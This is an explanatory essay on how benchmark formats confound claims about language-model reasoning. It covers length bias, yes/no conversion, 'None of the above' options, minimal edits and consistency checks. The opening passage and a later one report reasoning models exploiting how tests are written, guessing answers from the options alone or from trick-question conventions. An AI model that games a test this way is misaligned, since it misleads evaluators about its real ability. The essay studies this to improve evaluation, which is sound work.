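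A system can also pass by reasoning about how the test was written instead of about the questions themselves. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, gave 27 language models the answer options from multiple-choice benchmarks without the questions. Models trained to reason at length before answering did best. Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance, and on PIQA, which has two options per question, all but one of the reasoning models got more than 80% right. Even without the question, a model can reason about which option the test-writer probably meant to be correct. Yes/no questions leave no list of options to compare, although the wording of a single question can still contain clues to the answer.

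Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change one's opinion of a classifier. The table below assumes that four descriptions of the classifier are equally likely before the test, and it uses invented probabilities of passing.

| Description of the classifier | Chance of passing | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons from the passage | 95% | 42% | 3% |
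| Matches patterns in the passage | 90% | 40% | 6% |
| Relies on label frequencies | 2% | 1% | 57% |
| Reasons, but handles yes/no questions badly | 40% | 18% | 35% |

Passing the test almost rules out label frequencies as the explanation for a classifier's success. But it gives little evidence that the classifier is reasoning rather than matching patterns, because a good pattern matcher passes nearly as often as a classifier that reasons.

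### From "it fails" to "it used frequencies"

Failure on the test doesn't prove that a classifier relies on label frequencies, because some classifiers that don't rely on them will also score about 50%. In the last column of the table, label frequencies are the most likely explanation for the failure, but trouble with the format still has a probability of more than a third. Experiments are needed to estimate that probability, and several studies have tested the same questions in different formats.

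One is *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, the study of bird photographs and option length. The table gives fuller results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with descriptions that did not name the species.

| Length of the options | Choosing among four | Separate yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option shorter than the rest | 26.6% | 62.8% |
| Correct option longer than the rest | 93.4% | 45.7% |
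| All short | 61.0% | 51.3% |
| All long | 64.9% | 58.4% |

Where length misled the model, the yes/no format more than doubled its accuracy. (The paper's discussion compares the 26.6% with 69.1%, but the 69.1% is for descriptions that did name the species, on which accuracy rose from 50.7%.) Where all the options were short, accuracy fell by almost ten points under the yes/no format. A preference for long options cannot explain this fall, since no option was longer than the others. The photographs and descriptions were the same in both formats, so the format must be responsible.

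In the second row, the score falls from 93.4% to 45.7%. Some of that fall is the loss of an unearned advantage, but 45.7% is also well below the 62.8% in the row above, so the yes/no format reversed the effect of length here rather than cancelling it. The same happened with another model, InternVL 2.5-8B, on photographs of dogs: it scored 73.3% when the correct description was the short one and 32.5% when it was the long one. One possible reason is that a longer description contains more details, and low confidence in any of them may lead the model to answer "no". Anyone who converts labels into yes/no questions should therefore keep the questions about different labels roughly equal in length.

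Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared two multiple-choice formats across 22 language models, and neither was harder in general. In one, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. In the other, it never sees the list, and its answer is the option it rates as the most likely continuation of the text. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, average accuracy was 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with continuations. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose what happens next, it was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with continuations. Giving the models up to ten worked examples narrowed the gaps but did not close them all.

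The letter results for HellaSwag are close to the 25% expected from guessing and understate how well the models can do the task, but the continuation results may overstate it. Shen and Kejriwal's RoBERTa model picked the right HellaSwag ending 61% of the time when given the wrong beginning, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model followed the story.

### Wording, or the cut-off between labels?

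A low score can also come from a question that does not convey what the annotators meant. Šuppa and Kopčan tested this on TB-Dense, where Jev scored 54.4 when the question used the dataset's own definitions. An automatic search then rewrote the question using labelled examples, and a small logistic regression learned to turn Jev's answers into labels. The score rose to 62.4 in one run and averaged 61.1 over three runs.

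Most of the improvement was available without changing the question's wording. With the original wording and one fitted constant per label, Jev scored 60.0. When a language model rewrote the question from the task definition alone, without labelled examples or a fitted regression, Jev scored only 57.4, and the 95% interval for the gain from rewriting includes zero. The test set has only nine documents, so small differences between these figures mean little. The pattern is clearer on MATRES, where fitted constants alone raised Jev's score from 72.3 to 79.7 and the full search reached 79.4.

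A constant for each label plays the same role as the prior log odds in Bayes' rule, so part of Jev's shortfall on these datasets came from having too little information about label frequencies. It would therefore be wrong to read the low score as a sign that Jev used label frequencies as a shortcut.

### "None of the above"

Adding "None of the above" to a multiple-choice question makes it more like a yes/no question. A model can no longer rely on choosing the least implausible option, because it may have to decide that all the others are wrong. People now often cite large drops in accuracy on such questions to argue that models do not reason.

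Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU questions in three versions: the original, one with "None of the above" in place of the correct option, and one with it in place of a wrong option. When the phrase was the correct answer, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. When it was a wrong answer, it did little harm, and the models kept almost the same ranking as on the original questions (the correlation was 0.98).

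Tam and colleagues conclude that the models cannot examine and reject all the options. Their own training experiment complicates this conclusion. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3 8B, on questions without the new option. They also trained it on all three versions, once with only correct answers and once with pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

| Version of the questions | Trained without the option | Trained with it, correct answers only | Trained with it, correct and incorrect answers |
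|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| "None of the above" is correct | 28.5% | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| "None of the above" is wrong | 64.1% | 55.0% | 54.7% |

Practice with the format reversed most of the fall from 63.2% to 28.5%. The model had generated the practice answers itself, so the training probably taught it few new facts. However, the bottom row shows that the model became worse at questions where the option was wrong, so some of the recovery came from a greater tendency to choose the option. Average accuracy over the lower two rows still rose from 46.3% to 56.2%, but moving a badly placed threshold can have that effect even if the model is no better at telling right options from wrong ones.

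Other details also suggest a reaction to the format. Without this training, Llama 3 8B chose the option correctly 32.3% of the time when it was worded "None of the above" and 13.4% when it was worded "Answer not found". The wording should not matter so much if the model had worked out that nothing on the list was right. Some altered questions may also have had a defensible answer left. If "a fetus" is removed from a question about the stages of development, "an embryo" is nearly right. The researchers used GPT-4o to screen out such cases, but its decisions matched human ones on only 72.4% of a sample of 200 questions. Students have the same difficulty. In an educational study that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "None of the above" was correct, so a fall like this does not prove an absence of reasoning.

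The original conclusion has some merit. The drop was much smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. In mathematics, a model can calculate the answer first and then find that none of the options match it. In other subjects, it seems more likely to compare the options with one another, which works poorly when all of them are wrong. This is a limitation in how the models approach these questions, but it is narrower than an inability to reason.

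Raman and colleagues report what looks like the opposite tendency. In each four-option question, they replaced one option with a statement that no other option was correct. The replaced option was the correct one in a quarter of the questions. When the models were not shown the question, reasoning models chose this statement 55.82% of the time, more than twice as often as it was right, while other models chose it 30.05% of the time. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models often assumed that the task was a trick and that the statement was the usual answer to a trick question. That was a sensible guess, but it doesn't show how well they would have answered if they had seen the question.

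The excess disappeared once the models had seen the question. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose the statement in 58% of the cases where the statement was right and avoided it in 94% of the cases where it was wrong, so if anything, it chose the statement too rarely. The 42% it missed could come from faulty reasoning or from a bias against choosing the statement, and the totals can't distinguish the two.

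### Edits that flip the answer

A better way to separate reasoning from pattern matching is to change an input as little as possible while reversing its answer. Studdiford and Lupyan include such pairs. In one scenario, Ali turns on the stove with soup on it, and the soup gets warmer. People and models both do well on this version. If the soup is on the table instead, the expected answer is "colder", and both often get it wrong. A system that has linked "turns on the stove" with "warmer" would answer "warmer" in both cases, which is correct only when the soup is on the stove.

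The same difference appears across whole categories. People were right 92% of the time when an action changed an object's state, and 79% when a small edit to the scenario meant the action no longer changed it. For changes of position, the figures were 88% and 70%. On the edited position scenarios, gemma-4-12b on average scored the wrong completion higher than the right one.

Such results need careful interpretation because people can get an item wrong by making a reasonable assumption. A reader who learns that Ali has turned on the stove may assume that this matters to the soup, since storytellers usually mention details for a reason, but the answer key counts that assumption as a mistake. An edited item should therefore state the decisive fact plainly, and people should be able to answer it correctly.

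For questions about the order of events, the edit might swap "before" and "after" in the decisive sentence and leave the rest of the report unchanged. The test-maker can then score the two versions as a pair. In the invented example, the odds after a pass that the classifier was reasoning rather than pattern matching were 0.95 to 0.90, or about 1.06 to 1. If reasoners pass the edit test 90% of the time and pattern matchers 20%, also passing the edit test raises those odds to about 4.75 to 1.

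### Consistency across linked questions

The answer to one question sometimes limits the possible answers to another. For example, if the strike ended before the election began, then the election did not end before the strike began. A test-maker can check whether a system's answers to such questions are consistent with each other, even without knowing the right answers.

*The Art of Interrogation* (Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions about pictures, such as whether a boy is to the left of a cat. Mirroring the picture reverses the correct answer, and so does swapping the boy and the cat in the question. Cropping the picture doesn't change the correct answer as long as both stay in view. Each change therefore determines whether the answers before and after it should differ or match, and a pair of answers can be checked against that rule.

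A system that always confuses left and right would be perfectly consistent but always wrong. A system can also be consistent without looking at the picture. If it always puts the alphabetically first object on the left, it will reverse its answer when the objects trade places in the question, as it should. Mirroring the picture exposes this shortcut, because the correct answer reverses but the system's answer stays the same. A consistency test should therefore include changes to the input that reverse the correct answer while the question stays the same.

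Two random yes/no answers obey the rule half the time. Uscidda and colleagues use a stricter score. They collect K answers to each version of a question and pair them so that as few pairs as possible are consistent. A system that guesses then scores about 1/√(πK), or 14% for K = 16, while a system that always gives the same consistent answers still scores 100%.

In one study, researchers used the consistency score as a reward in training rather than as a test. On four kinds of spatial question, rewarding consistency alone worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers. The researchers infer that the models already had much of the ability but applied it erratically, which fits the view that competence can exceed performance. A high consistency score is weaker evidence of reasoning when a developer has trained the model to achieve it.

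### New combinations and easy items

A system may have memorised which answer goes with which pair of events. To check this, a test-maker can train a classifier on reports that pair strikes with elections and floods with festivals, then ask it about a strike and a festival. Both kinds of event appeared in training, but not together, so memorised pairs don't help. Nobody knows which combinations occurred in a language model's training data, so invented names are safer than real events for testing one.

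Studdiford and Lupyan kept the relation fixed and varied the things it applied to. For example, if something is north of Ali and Ali turns around, it is still north of Ali. People got this kind of question right 64% of the time for distant things such as cities and 58% for nearby ones such as paintings, and gemma-4-12b also did worse on the nearby ones. The difference for people is small, and the intervals overlap. The combinations are unusual rather than strictly new, so the comparison measures sensitivity to content but doesn't show whether a system has memorised particular pairs.

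The remaining check is to use the same format on items the system can certainly handle, as *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* does. The researchers first removed the correct description of a bird and offered three long wrong descriptions and "None of the above", which was now the right answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it only 3.2% of the time and InternVL 2.5-8B 17.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. When they did the same with easy questions about dogs, where the wrong options came from unrelated subjects, both models scored 100%. The models could evidently interpret the option and choose it, so their failure on birds must have had more to do with how plausible the wrong descriptions were.

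A model can score perfectly on easy items and still have a preference for or against an answer, because strong evidence can outweigh a preference that decides harder cases. When the researchers blurred the pictures and added "None of the above" to the original four options, InternVL chose it 85% to 97% of the time and Qwen only 5% to 10%, a difference that had not appeared on the easy items. A format control for yes/no questions should therefore include items ranging from easy to difficult, with equal numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers at each level, to show where a preference begins to affect the model's answers.
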